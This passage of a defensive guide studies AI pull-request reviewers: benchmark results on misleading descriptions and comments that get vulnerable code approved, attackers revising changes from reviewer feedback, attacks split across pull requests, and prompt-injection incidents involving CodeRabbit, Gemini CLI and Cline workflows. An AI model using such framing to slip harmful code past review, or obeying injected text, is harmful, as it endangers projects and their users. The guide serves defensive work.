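The two studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues counted only comments that got a reply, about 9% of the CodeRabbit comments they had collected, but a developer may fix the code without replying. Cynthia and colleagues counted a thread as resolved when somebody clicked the button to close it, which people can also do to dismiss a comment. Threads can also stay unresolved after the developer accepts the advice, as happened in 114 of 470 unresolved threads that Cynthia and colleagues read. Copilot can now resolve its own comments, so a project repeating this count should exclude the ones Copilot resolved.

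Projects also configure their AI reviewers differently. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) studied 178 established repositories that ran AI reviewers from workflows and found that 82.6% had changed at least one default setting.

Acceptance rates help maintainers decide whether a tool's comments are useful enough to justify the distraction. They don't measure how often the tool approves a bad change, because when it misses a fault, it leaves no comment about it to accept or reject.

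### Rejecting a change for the wrong reason

A reviewer can also correctly reject a change but miss a serious flaw in it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request that let users supply the identifier of a saved run. Code elsewhere in the repository did not check that the run belonged to the user's project, so one customer could access another's data. An AI reviewer blocked the change, but only because it displayed secrets in the browser. If the author fixes the display and asks for another review, the reviewer may well approve the change with the access flaw still in place.

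Chen and colleagues wrote down in advance which flaw a review of each change had to name and what evidence it needed. They ran CodeRabbit on 31 pull requests with a security flaw. It blocked 24 but named the actual flaw in only 16. In 14 of the 31, the flaw was a missing safeguard, such as an ownership check. CodeRabbit blocked 9 of those and named the flaw in 3. In 7 of the 31, confirming the flaw required evidence from outside the files that the pull request touched, and CodeRabbit named none of those flaws.

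Chen and colleagues call these pull requests malicious, but many came from honest fixes that had left part of a vulnerability open. They also built a rival reviewer, PRGuard, which had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws. In a separate run with a DeepSeek model, PRGuard blocked 22 of the pull requests and named the flaw in 22. CodeRabbit did slightly better on blocked changes alone.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a model that correctly reports a vulnerability but invents its cause from an outdated comment in the code. The paper's method has the model set out its reasoning in a fixed structure so that a second process can audit it stage by stage. A maintainer can do a simpler version by hand, counting each correct rejection in the trial as a catch only if fixing what the reviewer complained about would have made the change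 safe.

### Five hundred approvals without an incident

Customer.io, which sells messaging software, already lets an AI reviewer approve changes to the company's code. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports more than 500 AI-approved pull requests over three months and no production incidents. The median time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes for the changes the AI approved.

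A record of 500 approvals without an incident is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any incident rate up to about 0.6%. If each approval has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of 500 in a row without one is (1 − p)^500, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%. Statisticians approximate this bound with the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n trials without an event. At Customer.io's pace of some 2,000 AI approvals a year, a rate of 0.6% would mean 12 incidents a year. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 approvals without an incident.

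The calculation assumes that the approvals are independent and that future changes resemble past ones. Customer.io's system approves just over 60% of pull requests and sends riskier ones, such as changes to infrastructure, to people, so the bound applies only to the easier changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta reverted changes that went through its automated review a third as often as other changes, and that they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often, but that system, too, had selected them for being low-risk. A fairer test would send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two groups.

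Such a record is even weaker evidence about attacks. If one pull request in 1,000 were malicious, as in the example of 10,000, a sample of 500 would have a 61% chance of containing none. Customer.io's pull requests come from its own engineers, so very likely none were malicious. In that case, the record would have been just as clean whether the reviewer could stop every attack or none.

Attackers can also choose their timing, studying the reviewer and submitting a change once they expect it to pass. A trial on XZ Utils in 2022 or 2023 would have included plenty of Jia Tan's patches but no malicious ones. To learn how a reviewer handles attacks, a project has to deliberately test it on harmful changes, as the benchmark SEVRA-Bench does.

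### Repeating the trial when the reviewer changes

A trial measures a whole review workflow. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) presents its own results as applying to a specified workflow, not to AI review in general. If a project changes the model, prompt, tools or effort setting, it needs new measurements.

The Django experiment shows why a project can't guess how changing the model or effort level will affect its reviewer's errors. Going from medium to high effort, Opus caught one more wrong patch, Sonnet six more and Haiku seven more. Haiku's false alarms, the correct patches it rejected, rose from two at low effort to seven at medium, then fell to four at high. A project that tested Opus at medium effort and then switched to Haiku at medium to save money would accept 64% of the wrong patches instead of 47%. Prompts matter too. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* found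 fewer false alarms when the prompt asked only for a verdict.

The cheapest way to repeat a trial is to keep a fixed set of past pull requests with known outcomes, including as many faulty ones as possible, and run the old and new arrangements on all of them. Comparing verdicts change by change is more sensitive than comparing two averages. At high effort, for example, Opus caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted one that it had caught. Maintainers should recount the following:

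- faulty changes that the reviewer approved, with security flaws counted separately
- sound changes that it rejected
- rejections that named the wrong problem
- reviews that ended without a usable verdict, which happened in 10 of Sonnet's 270 reviews and 5 of Haiku's

They should also run the same arrangement twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. No verdict changed in 20 repeated Opus reviews, but a sample that small can't rule out a change rate of 16%.

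Copilot is harder to test because GitHub can change the models behind it and contributors can influence the effort level. A project that counts Copilot's approvals should test the lowest effort level a contributor can request, and repeat the test on a schedule and after each announced change. Until the new results are in, administrators can stop counting its approvals and keep its comments.

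## Testing the reviewer against contributors who misdescribe a change

A contributor can hide a harmful change by misdescribing it in the title, description, commit messages or code comments, all of which an AI reviewer normally reads along with the diff. In 2026, several research groups tested whether this framing can change the reviewer's verdict on harmful code, and which checks prevent it. Many of the tests used vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) that a project had already found and fixed, so that the researchers would know exactly what the reviewer should find.

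### The same files under five descriptions

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 497 files from real projects, of which 247 contained a known vulnerability and 250 were patched versions. Each model judged the files under five descriptions: one neutral, two suggesting a flaw, and two calling the code safe, one mildly and one firmly.

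Under the neutral description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable files, but it also flagged 95.7% of the patched ones. If a maintainer had 1,000 files, half of them vulnerable, Sonnet would flag 487 of the vulnerable files and about 479 of the patched ones. A flag would raise the chance that a file was vulnerable from 50% to only 50.4%, so the maintainer would learn almost nothing from it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse still, flagging 68.4% of both the vulnerable and the patched files.

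Some flags on patched files were still useful. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 such flags by hand and found that a quarter identified a real bug unrelated to the known vulnerability. Among Claude Opus 4.5's flags, more than half did. Even on vulnerable files, only 42.4% of Sonnet's flags and 54.0% of Opus's identified the actual vulnerability.

The next table compares the neutral description with the firm claim that the code was safe.

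| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Vulnerable files flagged: "safe" | Patched files cleared: neutral | Patched files cleared: "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 7.2% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 4.8% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
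| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o-mini mostly repeated whatever was in the description. Opus 4.5 was affected least, and its drop in detection was small enough to be chance. None of these models is current, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a sentence about the code changed how readily each one objected.

For the two strongest models, the damage is smaller than the drop in flags suggests. Sonnet flagged fewer vulnerable files when told they were safe, but 58.5% of the remaining flags named the actual flaw. Multiplying the flag rate by the share of flags that named the actual flaw gives a correct identification in about 41% of the vulnerable files under the neutral description and 44% under the reassuring one. Most of the flags Sonnet dropped had been raised for the wrong reason. However, the firm claim named the kind of flaw it denied, which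 may have helped the models find it. A flag raised for the wrong reason also has some value if it makes a person open the file, so a project that counts AI approvals loses some useful prompts for human review when those flags disappear.

### Reviewing the code without its description

Because reviewing a pull request is more complex than judging a single file, Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two systems that projects use, Claude Code run from a workflow and CodeRabbit. They prepared 33 pull requests, each of which would restore a known vulnerability to one of 20 open-source projects. When the pull requests had bare, neutral descriptions, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. When they had misleading text that an attacker had revised in response to the reviews, the systems approved 32 of the 33.

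The researchers then removed text from those 32 and ran the reviews again. Removing only the description restored detection in 16 cases. Removing the commit messages and code comments as well restored it in 12 more. The last four were the only ones the reviewers had also accepted under neutral wording, so removing the framing restored detection in every case where the framing had caused the miss. Three of those four acceptances came from a bug in CodeRabbit's own software, and CodeRabbit rejected all three changes once the researchers simulated a repair.

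Claude Code recovered fully once the description and either the commit messages or the comments were removed, while CodeRabbit recovered fully only once all three were removed. A project that hides only the description from its reviewer may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested defences for four vulnerability detectors that misleading code comments had defeated in more than 90% of cases. Leaving the comments in and telling the detectors to treat them all as untrusted gave limited protection. Two other defences helped substantially. In one, a separate call to the model analysed the code without its comments, and the main review started from that analysis. In the other, before the detector received the file, a second model deleted every comment that could not be verified from the visible code.

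The detectors in that study ran on older or small models, and current reviewers resist misleading comments far better. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that comments alone got only 2 of 159 harmful changes past a Claude Sonnet 5 reviewer, and 2 past GPT-5.5. Still, separating the two kinds of evidence takes little effort, and it doesn't depend on how well the model resists misleading comments.

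Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject hiding all text as a general policy because comments help models find real vulnerabilities. Without the description, a reviewer also can't check whether a change does what its author says it does, which is a main purpose of review. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested redaction only on harmful changes, so it is unknown how many good changes a reviewer would reject without the explanation.

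A sensible compromise is to review each change twice. In the first pass, the reviewer gets the code without the description, commit messages or comments, and looks only for security problems. In the second, it gets everything and checks each claim against the diff. It can add objections in the second pass but can't withdraw any from the first. A project that runs its own agent from a workflow can do this by changing the prompt. A project that uses a hosted app could open a copy of the pull request with blank text in a private repository, though the app would have to run a second review.

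### Known vulnerabilities under 15 framings

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested more framings and more reviewers. They took 150 public security fixes, covering ten common classes of weakness, and reversed each one to restore the old vulnerability. They wrote 15 descriptions for each reversal, which gave 2,250 harmful pull requests. The code was the same within each set of 15, so any difference in the verdicts had to come from the descriptions or from chance.

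Melo and colleagues tested eight AI reviewers that could read the diff, search the repository and look through its history before approving or rejecting a change. The reviewers' instructions did not mention security. The researchers measured how often reviewers rejected a change, and how often they rejected it because of the actual security flaw. Another model judged whether a rejection was for that flaw, and people checked samples of its judgements.

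Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 refused roughly 70% or more of the changes under every framing. The five weaker reviewers refused less than 40% under some framings, and Grok Code Fast refused 10% under one. Reviewers generally did well when they could check a claim against the diff and badly when the claim depended on something outside it.

The reviewers named the real flaw much more often for some types of flaw than for others. The two best, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, named it in more than 80% of cases where an attacker could insert commands into a database query or into the program itself. For use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, Opus 4.7 named the flaw in 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%. These figures are low partly because the scoring was strict. Reviewers often described the memory error accurately but got no credit because they didn't explain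 how an attacker could use it. A maintainer reading such a comment would probably still fix the right line.

Melo and colleagues first ran two cheap reviewers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, on 2,250 pull requests, then reported results only for the 1,062 that at least one of the two had approved. This saved money and made the test harder, but it means that no refusal rate in the study applies to harmful changes in general. If a strong reviewer refused 70% of the retained changes and would have refused all 1,188 discarded ones, its refusal rate on the full set would be about 86%. The selection also makes Haiku and GPT-5.4-nano look worse than they are, because it removed every change that both had refused.

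In other respects, the test may overstate the reviewers' ability. The vulnerabilities and their fixes were public, so the models may have seen them in training. Each description got only one attempt, and its author could not revise it. The benchmark also contains only harmful changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would score 100%. Sonnet 4.5 flagged nearly every patched file it saw, so this is a practical concern. A project that runs such a test on its own reviewer should include the fix for every vulnerability it restores, and count a success only when the reviewer rejects the harmful change and approves the fix.

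Newer reviewers have done better in a different test. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents hide 1,088 working flaws in maintenance work on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries. Reviewers had to find and repair each flaw, and the researchers then ran the attack on the repaired code. Sonnet 5 stopped 85% of the attacks, Opus 4.8 stopped 88% and GPT-6-Sol stopped 91%. The flaws were new, so memorised fixes can't explain the result. But all were memory errors, the researchers told the reviewers to look for memory errors, and the study didn't measure how many good changes the reviewers would have rejected.

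### What detailed feedback gives each kind of author

A reviewer that rejects a change usually explains why, and for an honest author the explanation is the most valuable part of the review. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment on 100 faulty patches that a reviewer had correctly rejected. Coding agents went on to solve the problem in 8% of cases when they received only the verdict, and in 21% when they also received an explanation.

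The reviewer's explanation also helps a dishonest contributor, because it shows what the reviewer noticed and, by omission, what it missed. Gong and colleagues measured this effect using 159 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 repositories in eight programming languages. Each vulnerability had a working exploit, a program that triggers the harm. An AI agent playing the attacker submitted the vulnerable code and could revise it after each rejection, with up to five reviews in total. An attempt succeeded only if the reviewer approved the change and the exploit, adapted where necessary, still worked on the approved code.

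The attacker succeeded in 33 of 159 cases (21%) against Sonnet 5 and in 25 (16%) against GPT-5.5. When it could also rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer, it succeeded in 70 cases (44%) against Sonnet 5. It succeeded in 41 cases when it could rewrite only the description and in 36 when it could only reply, and neither result differs reliably from 33. The increase came from combining the two, so a project gains a good deal by blocking either one. Copilot ignores replies to its comments, which is an advantage here.

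The attacker succeeded less often when it received less feedback. Against Sonnet 5, it succeeded 33 times when it saw the full explanation, 25 times when it saw only the verdict and the location of the problem, and 19 times when it saw only the verdict. Gong and colleagues conclude that reviewers should explain ordinary faults in full but withhold locations and explanations once a security problem appears.

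The advice to withhold everything but the verdict also hinders honest contributors. Doing so cut the attacker's successes by about two fifths in one experiment and honest agents' successes by more than three fifths in the other. The experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that withholding explanations hurts attackers more. It also does little against an attacker who rehearses on a private copy and can read every explanation there. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimate that one such rehearsal costs under $2.

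A better arrangement is to send the explanation of a security objection to a maintainer, who can pass it on to the contributor after reading the change. Honest contributors then wait longer but still get help.

### Five stricter reviews compared

Gong and colleagues also tested five ways to strengthen the review. They took the 33 harmful changes that Sonnet 5 had approved under its default instructions and let the attacker try again, with up to five reviews each, against five alternatives:

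- a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the default instructions
- static analysis, in which a program scans the code for suspicious patterns without running it, and the reviewer may not approve until it has dealt with every confirmed warning
- an instruction to inspect the whole change again in every round, not only the latest edits
- an instruction to work out the root cause of the vulnerability and check that the revision prevents it
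- a requirement to run the known exploit against the code before approving

The last four used Sonnet 5.

| Review | Harmful changes caught, of 33 | Total cost | Genuine fixes rejected, of 33 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0 | $12 | 0 |
| Stronger model | 18 | $96 | 0 |
| Static analysis | 20 | $50 | 0 |
| Whole change rechecked each round | 22 | $53 | 0 |
| Root cause checked | 23 | $52 | 0 |
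| Known exploit run | 29 | $73 | 0 |

The root-cause check offers the best value among the methods an ordinary project could use. It cost about $1.60 per pull request, compared with 36 cents for the default review, and it caught more than the stronger model for nearly half the price. But with only 33 cases, the differences between 18, 20, 22 and 23 are too small to rank these methods with confidence.

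The methods also caught different changes. Together, the five caught all 33, but three were caught only by running the known exploit. The other four methods combined caught the remaining 30, one more than the exploit test did alone, for about $7.60 per pull request. A project could afford that for the few changes that touch sensitive code.

The default review caught none of the 33 changes because Gong and colleagues chose ones it had missed, so some of the improvement under the stricter reviews may be luck. When Alexopoulos and colleagues reran Claude Code, with nothing altered, on harmful changes it had approved, it rejected them in 24% of the reruns. If Sonnet 5's default review is about as variable, running it again might have caught about 8 of the 33. The root-cause check still caught many more than that. Nobody ran the stricter reviews on the 126 changes the default review had stopped,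 and a stricter review might let some of those through.

All six reviews approved all 33 genuine fixes, which is encouraging. Sonnet 4.5 flagged 95.7% of patched files, but its task was different. It had to say whether a whole file, often hundreds of lines long, contained any vulnerability, while the reviewers here had to decide whether to accept one change, using newer models that could run the code. How a project phrases the question may matter as much as which model it picks. With only 33 fixes, each method's false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 9%, by the rule of three, and finished security fixes are probably easier to approve than a typical contribution.

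### Why testing the harmful behaviour works better

Default reviews failed in a consistent way. The reviewer objected to a specific problem, the attacker fixed exactly that problem, and the reviewer took the fix as proof that the change was safe. The vulnerability remained in code that the objection had not covered.

In a root-cause check, the reviewer tests whether the harm can still happen, rather than whether the contributor has addressed the reviewer's earlier complaint. In one case, a text-matching rule had let a crafted input keep the program busy for a very long time. The root-cause reviewer ran the revised rule on such an input, found that it was still slow, and rejected the change. A reviewer that only compared the new rule with the old complaint could have missed this.

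The check fails when the reviewer checks for the wrong vulnerability. In a library that packs data into a compact format, a malformed input could make the program call itself until it crashed. The root-cause reviewer carefully verified instead that an attacker could not tamper with the program's built-in objects, and it approved code that still crashed.

Running an exploit avoids much of this guesswork because the result doesn't depend on anybody's argument. Even so, it missed 4 of the 33. Some tests didn't cover certain paths or kinds of input, one reviewer tested for a different flaw instead, and in one case the tools needed to run the test were missing. In a library that interprets web addresses, the reviewer accepted a protection that worked only for ordinary web links, although it had found the same problem with other types of address.

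The figure of 29 is also an upper bound, because Gong and colleagues gave the reviewer the exploit. A real project has no exploit for an undiscovered vulnerability, but it can have one for every vulnerability it has fixed. Most of these studies simulate an attack that restores an old vulnerability. Automatically running a test for each past vulnerability on every pull request would stop many such changes without AI. The tests must come from the project's main code, not from the contributor's branch, or the same pull request could delete them.

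For new flaws, the reviewer has to write its own tests. Yang and colleagues found that doing so was more strongly associated with catching the flaw than any other behaviour they measured. Sonnet 5 wrote its own test input in 73% of the reviews that caught the flaw and 40% of those that missed it. For GPT-6-Sol, the figures were 85% and 48%. This doesn't prove that the tests caused the catches, because a reviewer is more likely to test a line it has already identified as suspicious.

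Running the project's existing tests did not help the reviewers catch flaws. All three ran them more often in the reviews that missed a flaw than in those that caught it. In one review, Sonnet 5 ran 22 tests, tried some 800,000 automatically generated inputs, saw no failure and approved the change without opening the commits that contained the flaw. A project that requires its reviewer to run tests should therefore require at least one that targets the changed lines.

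### Repeated attempts and a rule for security rejections

An attacker whose change is rejected can submit it again. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful change 4% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one approval in five attempts is then 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Over ten attempts it is about a third, and over 20 more than half.

Alexopoulos and colleagues took the 16 harmful changes that Claude Code had rejected under a neutral description and resubmitted each one ten times, unaltered. Claude Code approved them in 7 of the 160 reviews, or 4%. CodeRabbit gave approval in 11 of 130 reviews.

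But the attempts were not independent. All seven of Claude Code's approvals went to two of the 16 changes, and it rejected the other 14 every time. Ten attempts therefore got one change in eight through, rather than the one in three that the formula predicts. Asking again is useless for most harmful changes but nearly always works for a few borderline ones, and a project can't tell in advance which those are. Claude Code approved the two changes in 35% of their reviews, and at that rate five attempts would produce at least one approval 88% of the time.

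Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker learns from earlier ones, and the formula can then underestimate the risk. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 17 harmful changes that the reviewer rejected at first but approved after revisions based on its feedback. When they generated ten new descriptions for each change without using any feedback, only 7 of the 17 were ever approved.

In Gong and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 5 approved 33 of 159 harmful changes. It approved 26 of them within three rounds of review, so a limit of three rounds would have stopped only seven. Who reviews a change after the first rejection matters more. Sonnet 5 approved 10 of the harmful changes at the first review and the other 23 after first rejecting them. If every rejected change had gone to a person, the AI reviewer alone would have let through 10 changes instead of 33.

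This supports a rule that once the AI reviewer rejects a change on security grounds, a person must decide whether to accept it. The AI reviewer may still comment on new versions, but it can no longer approve them.

The person should read the whole change, not only the part that the reviewer objected to, because the reviewer may reject a change and then repair the wrong code. GPT-6-Sol did this in 79 of the 100 attacks it failed to stop in Yang and colleagues' test.

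The rule has to apply to the code as well as the pull request, because otherwise the contributor can close the rejected request and open a new one, perhaps from another account. A project can prevent this by recording which files a security rejection concerned and sending later changes to those files to a person until a maintainer lifts the restriction. A serious security comment should trigger the rule even when it comes with an approval.

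By default, GitHub lets Copilot resolve its own objection and then approve the change. A project that counts Copilot's approvals would need a required check that fails after a security objection and that only a maintainer can reset.

The rule adds work for maintainers, and how much depends on how often the reviewer raises false alarms. PRGuard, the experimental reviewer that Chen and colleagues built, wrongly blocked 4 or 5 of 50 complete security fixes, depending on the model behind it. At that rate, a person would have to read about one such fix in ten because of a mistaken objection. That seems a reasonable amount of extra work for changes to security-sensitive code. If a reviewer raised false alarms as often as Sonnet 4.5 did with whole files, the rule would send nearly every change to a person, and counting AI approvals would no longer save any time.

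The rule can't cover attempts that the project never sees. An attacker can rehearse on a private copy until a change passes and then submit it, so the public record shows only one review and one approval. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that, as an immediate measure, projects stop running AI security reviews on pull requests from contributors they don't trust, because an approval may create false confidence. Keeping the reviewer's comments but not counting its approval would avoid most of that danger.

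### Harm spread over several pull requests

All the rules so far treat each pull request separately, but an attacker can split a harmful change across several pull requests that do no damage until the last one is added. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 such attacks on ten web projects and frameworks, usually in two or three parts, and confirmed that each worked only when every part was present. They tested six combinations of reviewer and model, including Copilot and Claude Code, and counted an attack as detected if the reviewer correctly identified the danger in at least one of the pull requests.

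Splitting an attack across several pull requests left detection rates the same or up to five percentage points higher than when one pull request contained the whole attack, perhaps because the reviewer had several chances to catch it. Placing 16 genuine pull requests between the parts lowered detection by 5 to 13 points, and mixing each part with genuine work in the same pull request lowered it by 10 to 18 points. The best combination of tool and model, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, missed about a third of the attacks in both of these conditions.

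The amount the reviewer had to read at once had the largest effect. When the attacks were mixed with 24 genuine pull requests, three reviewers using Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 50% to 60% of the attacks if they reviewed each pull request separately, but only 16% to 22% if they received the whole batch together. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect with a newer model, Sonnet 5. It caught 90% of 143 attacks when it saw only the altered commits and those that depended on them, and 80% of the same attacks when it saw the full stretch of project history around them.

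These results suggest that an AI reviewer reading a month of merged changes before each release would miss most gradual attacks, at least with the smaller models. Reviewing each pull request on its own, with the history available to look up, works better. The three Haiku reviewers scored 4 to 11 points lower when the history was hidden. If a project wants a periodic review, it should give the reviewer the changes in small related groups, such as everything that touched the login code. The project can't reproduce Yang and colleagues' 90%, because their selection relied on knowing which commits the attacker had altered.

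Small, single-purpose pull requests help for the same reason. A maintainer can ask a contributor to separate a dependency update from a change to access checks, and can refuse to count an AI approval of a request that mixes the two. Splitting the request takes an honest contributor a few minutes and removes the condition under which all six combinations of reviewer and model did worse.

The reviewer also needs to judge what the parts of a change do together. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, two changes to a feature that remembers trusted browsers combined to let a stolen login survive a password reset. The reviewer described both changes accurately but treated them as a deliberate trade of security for convenience, and it raised no objection without checking whether the maintainers wanted that trade. To catch such trades, a maintainer can instruct the reviewer to list anything someone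 could do after the change but not before, and can send every change with a security-relevant entry on that list to a person.

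## Limiting what the reviewer can read, run and write

An attacker who can't get an approval may still be able to take over the reviewer's access. In January 2025, the AI reviewer CodeRabbit correctly commented that a pull request posed a critical security risk. At the same time, CodeRabbit's server was running the code in that pull request and sending the company's keys to its author, a security researcher.

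An AI reviewer reads text written by strangers, often while holding credentials (keys and tokens that let a program act on somebody's behalf). A project therefore has to decide what the reviewer could do if a stranger controlled it.

### Why prompt injection works

A model receives the project's prompt, the diff, the contributor's description and any tool output as a single sequence of text. Brackets, tags and quotation marks show where each part begins and ends, but they don't guarantee that the model will keep the parts separate. If a contributor's description contains an instruction, the model may treat it as part of the project's prompt.

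Databases have a similar weakness when a program pastes a stranger's text into a command. But a database follows exact rules, so if a programmer labels a stray quotation mark as ordinary text, the database will always treat it that way. A language model only estimates where one part of its input ends and the next begins. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that models often treated such marks as real boundaries even after a program had labelled them as ordinary text.

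Developers have made progress against planted instructions, which succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests against the best defences that Choi and colleagues tried. But text that imitated trusted information, such as the name of a comment's author, succeeded in up to 50% of tests against defended agents. In one demonstration, a fake tool response led a coding agent to merge a pull request without examining its code.

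Filters remove some of the danger. GitHub's documentation for its coding agent describes a filter that strips hidden characters from issues and comments before the agent reads them. But the filter can't remove misleading instructions written as ordinary visible text without also removing what honest contributors write. Since no known defence is complete, it is safer to limit the damage a misled reviewer can do.

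### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security, the researcher who tricked CodeRabbit, explains in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (2025) that the service ran dozens of code-checking tools on each pull request. One of them, Rubocop, could load extra code named in a settings file, and the pull request could supply both the file and the code. CodeRabbit normally ran such tools in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of its systems, but it ran Rubocop outside it.

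Amiet needed only a free trial and his own private repository. He obtained CodeRabbit's database password, its keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the private key of its GitHub app from the server. The GitHub key would have let him read and change code in the repositories of CodeRabbit's customers. He tested it on a few installations and stopped.

He reported the flaw on 24 January 2025 and published it on 19 August. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company switched Rubocop off within an hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. It found no evidence that anyone else had got in.

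On 4 December 2025, *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported that the security company Aikido had found a similar danger in workflows that projects run themselves. Aikido's account, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows that put strangers' text into the prompt of an agent with powerful credentials. Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, had such a workflow for sorting incoming issues (bug reports and requests). In a private copy with test credentials, Aikido got the agent to write its own keys into the text of an issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

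Someone attacked Cline, an open-source coding tool with a similar workflow. Its developers had set up an agent on 21 December 2025 to sort issues, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The agent did not review code, but it too read text from strangers and could run commands.

The agent's token could read the code but not change it. However, Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that the agent's workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. A cache stores files for later jobs to reuse, so an attacker who controlled the agent could plant files there, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal the publishing credentials.

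In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan says he reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach Cline. The company acted only after he published the flaw on 9 February. It removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February somebody used the still-valid token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours.

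Users were lucky that OpenClaw is legitimate software. Khan couldn't confirm how the attacker got in, but a separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker had found Khan's test before he published it and then used the issue-sorting workflow. Cline has since stopped using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials and no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens.

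### Which event starts the review

A review in a workflow starts in response to an event. On GitHub, the two main choices of event for a pull request from a fork (a contributor's own copy of the repository) are `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`.

| | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the workflow file | The submitted change, merged with the main code | The project's default branch, normally its main code |
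| Project's secrets | Not available | Available |
| Access token | Can't write | Can write, unless the project restricts it |
| Shared cache | Can't write to the main branch's cache | Since June 2026, can read the main branch's cache but not write to it |

Neither `pull_request` nor `pull_request_target` is suitable for an AI reviewer without further work. Under `pull_request`, the job has no secret key to call a paid model and can't post a review. It also uses the contributor's version of the workflow file, so a contributor could replace the review with a line that reports an approval. Under `pull_request_target`, the contributor can't rewrite the job, but the job has access to the project's secrets. If it runs any of the submitted code, that code may be able to steal the secrets.

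GitHub has made the second option less dangerous. Since 8 December 2025, these jobs have always taken the workflow file from the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before that, an attacker could open a pull request against an old branch that still contained a vulnerable workflow. GitHub also announced on 18 June 2026 that the standard step for loading code no longer loads a fork's code in these jobs by default.

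That refusal doesn't cover jobs that fetch the code with their own command or start from a comment instead of a pull request. Workflows pinned to an exact older version of the loading step aren't protected until somebody upgrades them. The refusal also doesn't prevent prompt injection, because a job that loads no code can still paste a stranger's description into a prompt.

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes a change to caches that closes the route through Cline's workflow. A job that an outsider can start from the main branch can no longer save files in the cache for a release job to load.

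Projects can also limit who starts a review. By default, the ready-made workflow steps for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run only when someone with write access triggers them. Each has a setting that lets anyone trigger them, which open-source projects have a reason to use because most of their contributors lack write access. Daelman calls the Claude Code setting extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, anyone who could trigger such a workflow could almost always extract a privileged token, even when their text was not in the prompt and Claude found it with its own tools.

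Having a maintainer start each review is safer, because attackers then can't make unlimited attempts on the live system. The maintainer still needs to check for suspicious text first, since the AI reviewer will read it no matter who starts the review. An organisation can enforce its choice with rules that GitHub outlined in March 2026, which can ban `pull_request_target` or specify which people and apps may start workflows.

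Old mistakes still leave some repositories open to attack. The Hacker News reports that a penetration-testing company scanned about 30,000 high-impact repositories and found more than 300 that were fully exploitable. An attacker with a free account could forge approvals, push code or steal credentials. That is only about 1% of the repositories scanned, but a project should make sure that outsiders can't produce an automated approval before it decides whether to count one.

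### What the token allows

To review a change, a program needs to read the code and post its findings. CodeRabbit's app also had permission to write to the code, which made its private key so valuable. A project that runs its own reviewer can give the workflow's token read access to code, write access to pull requests, and no other permissions.

On GitHub, write access to pull requests lets a program approve changes as well as comment on them, which makes it a powerful permission when approvals count toward merging. If a workflow is meant only to post advice, the separate setting that allows workflows to approve pull requests should therefore be off.

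Cline's case shows that a job can reach more than its token's permissions cover. A maintainer should also list the secrets, caches and connected services available to the job, and any internal network it can reach if it runs on the project's own machines.

### Running submitted code and using the network

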